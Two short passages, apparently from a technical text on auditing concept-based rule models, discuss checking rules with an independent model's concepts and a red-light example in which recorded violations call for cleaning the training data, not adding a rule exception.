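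If there are no concept labels, an auditor can apply the same rules to concepts from a model that was not trained with those rules, as Stein and colleagues did with Gemini. The most informative cases are those where the rules give the right answer only with the trained extractor's concepts. If a person finds that the independent model described the image correctly in such a case, the rules are probably at fault, but if it didn't, the case is little evidence about the rules.

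A theory may state what people should do, while the data record what they did, and statistical tests can't settle disagreements of this kind. Suppose the 40 violations are ordinary drivers who ran a red light because they were in a hurry. The concepts are right, the labels accurately record what the drivers did, and the violations cluster in one kind of scene, such as empty junctions at night. Every test above would support adding an exception for empty junctions, but the rule is correct, so the right repair is to remove those drivers from the training data.
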